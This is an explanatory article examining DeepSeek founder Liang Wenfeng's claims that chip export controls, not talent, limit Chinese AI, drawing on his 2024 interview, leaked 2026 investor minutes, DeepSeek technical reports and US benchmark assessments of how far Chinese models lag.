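# Liang Wenfeng's claim that chips, not talent, constrain Chinese AI

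## What Liang said in 2024 about money, chips and talent

Liang Wenfeng is the founder of DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, that builds large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He rarely speaks in public, and when he does, people cite him on both sides of the argument over US export controls, the rules that forbid, or require a licence for, the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. He is usually associated with the claim that chips, not talent, hold Chinese AI back. That wording comes from minutes of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which leaked that July, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts. DeepSeek has never confirmed the minutes. In July 2024, Liang made a narrower claim on the record, telling the Chinese outlet Waves that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips.

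### High-Flyer and its 10,000 chips

Liang grew up in a small city in Guangdong in the 1980s, the son of a primary school teacher, and studied AI at Zhejiang University. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer (幻方), a hedge fund that trades on mathematical models instead of human analysis, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile from January 2025. The fund did well. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), the first of Liang's two interviews with Waves, put its size at more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. High-Flyer's first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 chips. The second, Firefly II, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A business partner quoted in Fortune (2025) described a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who talked about a 10,000-chip cluster but could say little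 about it except that he wanted to build it.

DeepSeek had a rich parent company and a stock of hardware when High-Flyer set it up in May 2023. According to a count Yu took from the Chinese business press, at most five companies in China owned more than 10,000 such chips.

Language models require huge numbers of simple calculations, both in training, when a model is adjusted to fit patterns in billions or trillions of pieces of text, and in inference, when the finished model answers requests. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for rendering video, do many of these calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor does them one after another. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the largest models can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Because so many chips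 have to work as one machine, it matters both how many operations each chip performs per second and how fast it passes data to the others. "Compute" usually means the total computing power a laboratory can use to train, test and run its models. The same briefing mentions a cluster of 16,000 GPUs that Meta was building in 2023 and one of 22,000 at the startup Inflection AI. By that standard, High-Flyer's 10,000 older chips were a respectable but no longer exceptional holding.

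### What "embargo" meant in July 2024

High-Flyer had its A100s before Washington restricted them. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China, according to a company filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). In October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence for advanced chips going to China and set a presumption of denial for most applications.

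That first rule had a gap that matters for DeepSeek. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule applied only to chips that were above a threshold of processing power and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the processing power and slowed the connection. Its A800, on sale from November 2022, was an A100 with a 400-gigabyte-per-second link, and in March 2023 the company offered the H800 as the counterpart to the H100. Chinese laboratories could buy the A800 and H800 without a licence. DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

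In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed the gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the rules would drop connection speed as a test and add performance density. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if its total processing score reached 4,800, or if the score reached 1,600 and came to at least 5.92 per square millimetre of chip. The second test covers efficient smaller chips that a buyer might otherwise buy in large numbers. Nvidia (2023) listed the A800, H800, A100 and H100 among the products covered, along with a gaming card, the RTX 4090. The industry expected 30 days' grace, but Fortune (2023) reported that the government told Nvidia within a week that the limits on its data-centre chips applied at once. According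 to *Export Controls* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the department put its chip rules into force before the public had finished commenting on them, partly to prevent stockpiling.

So by July 2024 a Chinese company could not, in practice, buy the chips that its American competitors were buying. "Embargo" is a fair word for the most advanced chips but too strong for compute in general, because the company still had other ways to get it. It could keep using the chips it had already imported. It could buy the H20, a cut-down H100 that Nvidia had announced for China in November 2023 and that suited inference better than training. It could also rent time on advanced chips from cloud companies, including American ones. CSET pointed out that the 2023 rule had left this option open.

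### The answer about fundraising

Waves (暗涌), a sub-brand of the technology news company 36Kr, published its second interview with Liang on 17 July 2024. DeepSeek had released its V2 model that May at a price of 1 yuan per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), about one-seventieth of what GPT-4 Turbo cost, and had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. Well into the conversation the interviewer asked whether DeepSeek had any plans to raise money. There had been press reports that High-Flyer would spin it off and list it on the stock market, and AI startups in Silicon Valley tended to end up tied to a large company. Liang said there were no such plans in the short term, and went on:

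我们面临的问题从来不是钱,而是高端芯片被禁运

Liang's remark translates almost literally as "the problem we face has never been money, but high-end chips being embargoed". The China Academy's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025) has "Our challenge has never been money; it's the embargo on high-end chips". The translator Cosmia Nebula, whose English version of both interviews circulates widely, also uses "the embargo on high-end chips". *Deepseek*, the annotated translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, has "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

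The translations differ slightly in wording but not in sense. 禁运 is the ordinary Chinese word for an embargo, and its two characters mean "forbid" and "transport", which explains ChinaTalk's word "shipments". "Bans on shipments" perhaps conveys the meaning better to an English reader, since it suggests particular goods stopped at a border and not a country cut off from trade. In every version, as in the Chinese, Liang said "we" in reply to a question about DeepSeek's own financing, and he contrasted the embargo with money. He did not mention talent, Chinese AI as a whole, or the United States by name in this answer.

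DeepSeek was making a small profit on V2 by Liang's account, and High-Flyer paid for the research, but his claim that money had "never" been the problem is a little overstated. In May 2023 he had told Yu that DeepSeek was talking to possible funders and that venture capitalists were hard to win over for research because they wanted a quick route to a product and an exit. (He added that DeepSeek had computing power and engineers, which in Nebula's English is "equivalent to half the chips". This probably means gambling chips, not semiconductors.) Liang had found investors unsuited to his plans and could do without them, so he had good reason to say that money was not the problem. He also didn't say how many chips DeepSeek had, how many it wanted, or what it would have done with them.

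Liang said in the interview that anyone at DeepSeek with an idea could use the training cluster's chips without approval, and that there was no cap on how many. This is surprising if the shortage was severe, because companies usually ration what they are desperately short of. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek had enough chips to try out ideas but too few to train a much larger model. That would fit his 2023 remark that researchers' thirst for compute never ends, because each small experiment makes them want a bigger one, but he did not say this explicitly in 2024.

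Nothing in the 2023 interview suggests that Liang saw the controls as DeepSeek's main difficulty then. He talked about chips as something High-Flyer had wisely collected, with 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and 10,000 by 2021. The claim that a shortage of high-performance chips was the most direct limit on generative AI in China came from Yu, in the introduction. Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China at the time but no longer could five months later, which may be enough to explain Liang's change of tone.

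### What he said about people

A few questions before asking about fundraising, the interviewer told Liang that pure research was a luxury in China because few companies had the capital for it. Liang pointed to the profits of ByteDance and Tencent and said that Chinese innovation certainly did not lack capital. It lacked, in ChinaTalk's translation, "confidence and knowledge of how to organize high-density talent for effective innovation". He also ruled out money in the famous sentence, but there he named chips as the constraint.

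This is the closest he came in 2024 to naming what held back China rather than his company, and his answer, which he repeated several times, was about people. He said the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years that everyone talked about. When ChatGPT appeared, he said, Chinese investors and large companies decided the gap was too wide and turned to applications. He even attributed the weakness of Chinese chips partly to their makers' lack of a technical community and reliance on second-hand information, while Nvidia could draw on a whole Western industry that saw the next generation coming.

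But Liang did not think China was short of able people. The team behind V2 consisted of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and others only a few years out of education. None had come back from abroad. Asked about the common view that the 50 best people in the field might all be working outside Chinese companies, he granted that they might not be in China and added that "perhaps we can train such talents ourselves". The Chinese original includes the word "perhaps", but The China Academy's translation turns the remark into an aim. Liang thought China's best people went unrecognised because so few organisations there attempted hard research that nobody had a chance to spot them.

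Liang could point to multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Waves reported that it cut memory use to between 5 and 13 per cent of the standard design's. One young researcher came up with the idea, and a team spent months making it work. This is good evidence that people who had trained and worked only in China could do original work on model design, but weaker evidence about how many such people there were.

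His hiring policy had not changed since 2023. When asked that year whether he would recruit from laboratories such as OpenAI's, he said that experience helps with short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run, and that China had plenty of suitable candidates by that standard. He also said that DeepSeek was short-staffed, was borrowing people from High-Flyer and still needed more. He did not say in either interview that the lack of chips was what kept Chinese researchers from becoming better.

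### The fourfold estimate

Liang gave one set of numbers in 2024, in units of computing power, but they don't measure the chip shortage. He gave them while explaining why DeepSeek designed its own model architecture instead of copying Llama, Meta's freely available model, which he judged to be two generations behind the best foreign work. The interviewer asked where the gap came from.

He split it in two. The best Chinese work was perhaps a factor of two behind the best foreign work in model structure and training dynamics (how a model is built, and how well the training process goes), so that a Chinese laboratory needed twice the compute for the same result. It might be another factor of two behind in data efficiency, meaning that it needed twice the training data, and again twice the compute, to get to the same place. The two multiply, because a laboratory that has to process twice as much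 text also pays the doubled price for each piece of it:

2 (structure and training) × 2 (data) = 4 times the compute for the same result

If a leading American laboratory trains a model on 10,000 chips in a month, then by Liang's estimate the best Chinese laboratory would need 40,000 of the same chips to do so in a month, or four months with 10,000.

The comparison assumes that both sides use the same chips, so it measures a gap in know-how, which lifting every export control would not have changed. Better research could have removed the factor of four without any extra chips, and Liang said DeepSeek's work was to keep closing these gaps. The estimate is still indirectly relevant to the chip shortage, because a laboratory that wastes three-quarters of its compute runs short much sooner than one that wastes none.

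It was also a rough estimate. Liang said "might" about both factors and cited no measurements, and if part of the data problem resulted from poorer model structure, multiplying the two counts that part twice. Nebula's English version compares DeepSeek with "the best domestic or foreign level", which leaves it unclear who is behind whom. In the Chinese, China's best is behind the best abroad. ChinaTalk's "four times more computing power" is a close translation of the Chinese idiom, but multiplying the factors gives four times as much, which is three times more.

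### From DeepSeek's chips to Chinese AI

The claim that chips, not talent, constrain Chinese AI extends Liang's 2024 remark about DeepSeek to the whole country. But DeepSeek was not a typical Chinese AI company. It had a hedge fund to pay its bills and a large stock of chips from before the export controls. In the same interview, Liang said that China's six other large-model startups were still burning money and that two or three of them might survive. Money was plainly a problem for those companies, whatever their chip supply.

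The claim also replaces money with talent as the thing that is not the main constraint. But a company with plenty of money can still be short of both chips and good researchers. Liang's view of talent in July 2024 was mixed. He thought China had able people but did not know how to organise them, lacked the confidence to let them try, and got perhaps a quarter as much out of each chip as the best laboratories abroad. Both changes to his claim appear only in the minutes of 2026. There Liang names computing resources as China's biggest gap with the United States, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, and calls the shortage of talent "only a phase" in the English text of The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*.

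## How a chip shortage holds back a laboratory with money and researchers

Liang made the wider claim in a closed online meeting in May 2026, with institutions that were about to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The public knows it only from a machine transcript dated 20 May. 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, put the meeting at 3 hours and 44 minutes and the transcript at 34,000 Chinese characters. Liang talked for about two and a half hours, then took questions for roughly another hour. The transcript spread on the night of 22 July, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest on a Chinese technology news site.

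### How far to trust the minutes

The business news site Huxiu published the text the next morning with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the transcript, an AI had tidied it, and the file did not show who was speaking (虎嗅网, *梁文锋投资者交流会*, 2026). Names and figures might be wrong, and Huxiu had not checked them against a recording.

Some of the transcription errors are easy to spot. An investor asks about coding agents catching up with the "Office" and "MIS" level. The Low Down, which translated selected questions and answers into English, explains "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but the words are more likely errors for Opus and Mythos, two models from the American company Anthropic. The transcription software could also have gotten numbers wrong.

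The meeting almost certainly took place. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that it happened in May and that the content was genuine. In June, before the leak, Liu (2026) described the meeting in *DeepSeek Financing Story* and reported several remarks that later appeared in the transcript. Liu also described an investor whose questions were so long that Liang forgot one and needed to hear it again, and the transcript contains a very similar scene. So the argument is very probably Liang's, but none of this evidence verifies the figures. By October, DeepSeek had still not confirmed the record, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

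The host had asked the investors not to share numbers, especially the chip count. After the leak, DeepSeek told prospective backers that it was suspending a second funding round of at least 10 billion yuan. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that this was partly because the online reports had frustrated Liang. According to ChinaTalk, he also postponed plans for a stock market listing.

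Some of the figures changed on their way from the full Chinese text into news reports:

| Point | Full Chinese text | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H-equivalents | DeepSeek's own holding | China's holding, in a one-line description by 虎嗅网 |
| Lag behind the US | Several estimates, from 6 months to 2 years | 12 to 18 months, in Yicai Global |
| Huawei's 950 against Nvidia's GB300 | A substitute at system level, but four Huawei chips do the work of one Nvidia chip, two years later | Comparable in performance and price, in Yicai Global |
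| Compute as the cause of all other gaps | "We might think" so | A flat statement, in Yicai Global |
| Close of the first round | Not given | Late May in Yicai Global, June in Fan and Li |

H-equivalents express a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H-series chips with the same computing power. Liang's figure of 20,000 H-equivalents would be implausibly small for the whole of China. Even as DeepSeek's total, the figure is imprecise, because Liang did not say whether he was counting in H100s or the weaker H20s. He said most of the machines had arrived in the previous month or two and many might still be on their way.

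### From fewer chips to less practised researchers

Liang told the investors that China was behind the United States because of resources, and that people were not the bottleneck. He accepted that Chinese researchers were on the whole somewhat behind American ones, but said this was because they had less compute and so fewer chances to run experiments.

Liang covered this in only a couple of sentences, and this paragraph expands on them. Nobody can reliably predict how well a new model design will work, so laboratories train small models, compare them, and repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, since some improvements fade as a model grows. Suppose a useful test takes 500 chips for a week. A laboratory with 20,000 chips free for research can run 40 such tests a week, and one with 200,000 can run 400. Researchers at the second laboratory see ten times as many ideas succeed or fail, some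 of them at sizes the first cannot try. After a few years they will know more, even if the two groups started out equally able.

Liang gave two reasons for thinking that researchers in both countries are equally able. First, he said they are largely the same people, since Chinese graduates went abroad or stayed more or less at random rather than by ability. The transcript is garbled here, but he seems to have guessed that slightly more than half of the very best had left. Second, he said China has a larger population and many new graduates every year.

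This comparison covers only Chinese researchers. American laboratories also hire Americans, Europeans, Indians and others, so an even split of China's graduates would still leave the United States with more of the top researchers. Liang offered no figures to support any of his claims about this.

His second reason was that earlier shortages of skilled workers had not lasted. In The Low Down's translation, he recalls that companies were once short of people who could build websites, and later of engineers for internet servers, but that each shortage passed in two or three years because many people trained for the work. He says even the shortage of airline pilots ended quickly, though pilots take a long time to train.

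The pilot example works against Liang's argument, because an airline needs aircraft to train pilots quickly, and by his own account Chinese researchers don't have enough chips. If researchers learn by running experiments that need those chips, the talent gap should last as long as the chip gap. Liang thought Chinese chip production would still be a problem in 2028, though perhaps not five years on.

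The two arguments fit together better if they concern different people. The investor had asked about the wider industry, meaning companies that would reproduce DeepSeek's models or build on them. Engineers can learn that work on modest hardware, and two or three years is a believable estimate. People can learn to train the largest models only where someone is doing it. Liang, however, did not draw this distinction and extended his answer to companies that build models.

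### Smaller models and stretched compute

Chips also limit the size of the model a laboratory can train. Many current models use only some of their parameters, or adjustable numbers, to process each token. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of these active parameters multiplied by the amount of text.

Liang put the largest American models at about 800 billion active parameters and the largest Chinese ones at some tens of billions. He said DeepSeek was working at a scale of 50 billion. On the same amount of text, a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 16 times as much computing as one with 50 billion. He did not name the American models or explain how he knew their size, and leading American companies generally keep these figures secret, so the 800 billion is probably an informed guess.

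Liang said he had chosen DeepSeek's model size by working backwards from the resources he had, not because the company thought that size was enough. He said DeepSeek had not come near the point where making a model larger stops helping, and that people in Silicon Valley who said growth in scale was reaching its end were describing only Silicon Valley. His next step was a model of about 150 billion active parameters, and on an optimistic view, training could start at the end of 2026.

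The experiments and the final training run also compete for the same chips. Liang said DeepSeek could train a much larger model if it insisted, but it could not do enough research beforehand, so he preferred to do thorough work on a model small enough for the chips available. A finished model with 800 billion parameters would still take too much computing power to run, because each answer uses computing power in proportion to the number of active parameters.

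A laboratory short of chips can try to get more from each one. In *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), elsewhere's collection of 52 remarks from the investor meeting, Liang explains that more efficient computing lets DeepSeek take on a larger model with the same hardware, while a big company can solve the problem by adding resources. If engineers halve the work needed per parameter, the same chips can train a model twice the size on the same text.

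A laboratory short of chips can also accept being late. Liang said that being behind gives a laboratory time and lets it use clever methods. He summed up DeepSeek's position as one to two years behind the United States with one-twentieth of the compute, but within a few sentences he also put the delay at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and "simply put" two years. Elsewhere in the meeting he said he thought Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones that same year. He wanted to cut the lag to six months and then three, but with more than one-twentieth of the United States' compute. Yicai Global's report omitted that condition.

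Liang's one-twentieth figure isn't directly comparable with his 2024 view that Chinese laboratories needed four times the compute for the same result. In 2024 he was comparing the best work on each side at the same moment, while in 2026 he was comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones released a year or two earlier. By then, every laboratory needed less compute to reach the same standard. If, say, the compute needed for a given result fell to a third every year, a two-year delay would account for a factor of nine, leaving a factor of about two for DeepSeek's own efficiency to explain.

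### When supply is the limit and when money is

Economists call an input a binding constraint if more of it would raise output now, while more of the other inputs would add little. For a laboratory that is buying chips, the rule is:

chips obtained = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and available supply

If the first number is smaller, money binds, and an investor can help. If the second is smaller, extra money stays in the bank.

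DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to Sinocism (2026). He told the investors that he would gladly spend all of it on Nvidia chips within six months, because money in the bank earned about 2 per cent, while a chip used to serve customers paid for itself in ten months. But he did not expect to manage it, and said that DeepSeek's purchasing department would have done extremely well if it spent 20 billion yuan in the year.

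Suppose that each chip, together with its share of the servers and buildings, costs 2 million yuan. The price is invented, but it makes the sum easy:

- 50 billion ÷ 2 million = 25,000 chips that the money could pay for
- 20 billion ÷ 2 million = 10,000 chips that DeepSeek could find in a very good year
- chips obtained = the smaller number, 10,000

Doubling the budget would leave the result at 10,000. Supply binds, as it did in Liang's 2024 remark.

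Price and supply are not entirely separate. Liang would pay a premium for chips, but only within reason, and a buyer willing to pay any price could presumably find more. So "available supply" means the chips on offer at a price he would accept. His ten-month payback also depends on customers, and he told the same investors that sales to businesses would be limited by demand rather than compute. The chips he could not get would therefore have mattered more for research than for revenue.

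The result changes if the aim is to match the largest American models. Liang estimated that training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting chips for research. He said that even the whole 50 billion yuan would not be enough. At the invented price of 2 million yuan per chip, removing every restriction would let DeepSeek buy 25,000 chips instead of 10,000, but lack of money would then stop it halfway to the 50,000 it needs.

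Liang did not give the price that determines how firm this second limit is. Fifty billion yuan divided by 50,000 chips is 1 million yuan each, or about $148,000. If a GB300 and its supporting infrastructure cost more than that, he is right that the money would not cover a training cluster. If they cost less, he must also have been counting research, running costs or the premium that a Chinese buyer pays. His remark that DeepSeek could force the training through suggests that he did not consider the limit absolute.

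Huawei was not going to fill the gap soon. It had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 of its 950 chips, while the large internet companies were getting well over 100,000, by Liang's account. At four to one, 16,000 Huawei chips do the work of 4,000 from Nvidia:

4,000 ÷ 50,000 = 8 per cent of the chips needed to train a model of the largest size

Liang said that this was enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of model but not the next.

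He also gave investors two explanations for the shortage other than export controls. The first was that Chinese companies invest less capital in AI than American companies do, which he said leaves them with less compute, as does the difficulty of buying chips. The second was that China divides its resources among too many companies. In The Low Down's translation, he counts perhaps three American companies building the large general models that others build on, and "far too many" in China, each doing the same work with a small share of the resources. He expected the number in China to fall to three or four. If it did, each remaining company could have far more compute without China importing more chips.

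### Ideas, labelled data and the team

More chips would not solve every problem on Liang's list. He thought the next big advance would be continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. Nobody had found a method that worked. When an investor asked how he divided resources between this and more predictable projects, Liang answered that there was nothing to divide, because this kind of exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He said anyone could try it, and compared it to a lucky dip.

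This is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute explains every difference between China and the United States. If the most important open problem needs ideas more than chips, a Chinese laboratory could solve it first, and the chip shortage would be a poor excuse for failing to. Liang could reply that good ideas come from long experience with experiments, or that a promising idea eventually needs a large test, but he says neither in the transcript.

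Another difficulty is labelled data, the examples that people write, check or grade so that a model can learn from them. Good examples on hard subjects need expensive experts. Liang first attributed the gap with American companies to money, saying that high-quality labelling cost as much in China as in the United States and was more than DeepSeek could afford with its level of capital. Later, when an investor asked whether the new funding would help, he said the bottleneck was time. American laboratories had started earlier, Chinese ones had worked on it seriously for only about half a year, and neither more money nor more chips would speed it up much. He expected the problem to be largely under control within a year.

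The second answer may just be more current, because DeepSeek was about to have far more money. Either way, the constraint was something other than chips. Liang also said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. If that is even roughly true, the company was short of skilled people in the ordinary sense, because people who could take over the labelling would have freed some of its best researchers for other work.

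Before he turned to the gap with the United States, Liang told the investors that keeping the team together was DeepSeek's one core interest on which it could not give way. He is quoted elsewhere as saying that if the team stayed stable, he would certainly achieve artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In the full text, he said that neither money nor resources were a problem. A little later he named resources as the only gap between DeepSeek and the Americans, using the same Chinese word, 资源.

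Liang probably meant that a chip shortage would only delay DeepSeek, while losing the team could keep it from reaching its goal at all. He said that any setback other than losing his people would make the company perhaps a year late. This also explains why he worries about losing staff when China has plenty of talent. A country can train thousands of new researchers in three years, but a company that loses the few dozen people who built its models can't replace what they know about working together. Liu reported that Liang's most important demand of investors was that they not poach his staff or encourage them to start companies. The funding round also gave employees valuable stock options, which Liang said had greatly reduced what he considered DeepSeek's biggest risk.

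## What the evidence shows about chips and talent

DeepSeek publishes a technical report with each major model, and these reports are on the record, unlike the leaked minutes. They give model sizes, the amount of training text and test results. Anyone can use those figures to estimate roughly how much computing a model took.

### What one training run costs

DeepSeek released V3, the model that made it famous, in December 2024. Training took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. That is about $2 per chip-hour, which is a rental price.

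The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the $5.5 million covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many people nevertheless took it for the cost of building V3. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips. The final run used 2,048 chips for just under two months. Liang's complaint is mostly about the excluded work, since he says Chinese researchers lack compute for experiments.

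A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. The parameter and token counts come from DeepSeek, with those for V4 in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

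V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much computing as V3. If DeepSeek's chips worked as efficiently as they had for V3, the run needed about 8.2 million H800 hours. The 20,000 H-equivalents that Liang mentioned to investors could complete it in 17 days. A model with 800 billion active parameters, his estimate for the largest American ones, would take the same chips about nine months to train on the same text. These figures are rough, but they support his account of where the shortage limits DeepSeek. The company has ample chips for the final training run of a model of its current size, but not for one 16 times larger.

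V4-Flash is evidence of the researchers' skill. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash's base version, the model before fine-tuning, beat V3.2's on most benchmarks. V3.2 is built on V3, so V4-Flash did better with about three-quarters of V3.2's compute or less. Better design and more training text compensated for the smaller amount of compute.

### The same team with four times the compute

DeepSeek's own paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes one of the model's weaknesses to compute. The model knew less about the world than leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning that it was trained with fewer computing operations. The researchers planned to fix this with more pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. The paper also lists two weaknesses that it does not attribute to compute. V3.2 needed more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to reach answers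 of the same quality, and it did worse on complex tasks.

V4 allows a rough test of how compute affects performance, because the same team trained the Flash and Pro versions at the same time on nearly the same amount of text. Pro took about four times as much compute. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Pro scored 57.9 per cent on a test of factual recall, against 34.1 for Flash, and 67.9 per cent on a set of command-line computing tasks, against 56.9. The extra compute made almost no difference on problems from a February 2026 mathematics contest, where Pro scored 95.2 per cent and Flash 94.8.

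So more compute helped with knowledge and long practical tasks, even with the same researchers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because Pro also has nearly six times as many total parameters, and DeepSeek attributes the gain in knowledge to the larger parameter count. But a laboratory also needs more hardware to hold those parameters.

At the end of the V4 report, DeepSeek's researchers say they kept many tested components to reduce risk, which left the design rather complicated. They also say they don't fully understand why two of their methods for keeping training stable work. More chips would let them run more experiments on both problems, but researchers would still have to work out the explanation.

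### Chips in stock and chips in service

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's holdings vary a lot. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, shared with High-Flyer. It counted some 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and most of the rest were H20s. An H20 performs only about 15 per cent as many operations per second as an H100, so the total is less impressive than it sounds:

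10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100-equivalents

Even so, this is more than the 20,000 H-equivalents Liang claimed sixteen months later, when he said most of his machines had only just arrived. SemiAnalysis may have counted chips that DeepSeek never had, or High-Flyer may have kept a large share for trading. The 10,000 H100s are the most doubtful part, since Nvidia could not export them to China without a licence. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s and the 2,048 H800s used for V3 are documented, but together they equal only about 5,000 H100s.

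DeepSeek has been more open about its shortage of chips for serving customers. When it released V4 in April 2026, it said the service would have throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems would ship at scale, according to the South China Morning Post. EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* also reports that DeepSeek attributed the problems to limits on high-end hardware. This is the best evidence that a chip shortage affected DeepSeek's business in 2026, because the company announced it despite some damage to its image. However, this evidence concerns inference, and a laboratory can be short of chips for customers while having enough for research.

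DeepSeek's competitors had capacity problems too. DeepSeek's researchers left gaps in their V4 results because the services for two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, were overloaded. They also dropped GPT-5.4 from one set of tests because OpenAI's service failed to respond to many of their requests, so an overloaded service alone does not show that export controls are the cause.

Much less is certain about R2, the expected successor to DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Reuters reported in February 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release it in early May, but it did not appear. In August the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on Huawei chips after the authorities encouraged it to, but had run into persistent technical failures and gone back to Nvidia for training. It also reported that data labelling had taken longer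 than expected. According to earlier reports, Liang was not satisfied with the model's performance. DeepSeek had never announced a release date and has not confirmed any of these explanations. If the Financial Times is right, the quality of Chinese chips and their software delayed DeepSeek by months, but data and performance were problems as well.

### How far Chinese models lag

The most careful public measurements come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI models. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

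CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model a level of ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. On its ability scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times higher. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

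DeepSeek estimated its own lag on reasoning at three to six months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. On one of these, in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three mathematics tests, the largest difference was 3 points.

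Chinese models did better in the summer. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, has a longer record:

| Measured by | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2026 | V4 Pro on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
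| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, all tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

Epoch AI's other widely quoted figure, a four-month lag since January 2026, compares models that anyone can download with closed ones, not China with the United States. All these figures are smaller than most of Liang's estimates, which ranged from six months to two years.

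News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent by October. Such figures depend heavily on which tests are used, since a set of school mathematics contests would show almost no gap.

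The newest results conflict. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, 3 points behind the best American model. A month later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Some also suspect that benchmark scores overstate Chinese models' abilities. The newsletter Import AI (2026) praised Kimi K3 but found it brittle in a way that suggested tuning to the benchmarks. In the cybersecurity tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

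### What a steady lag means for chips

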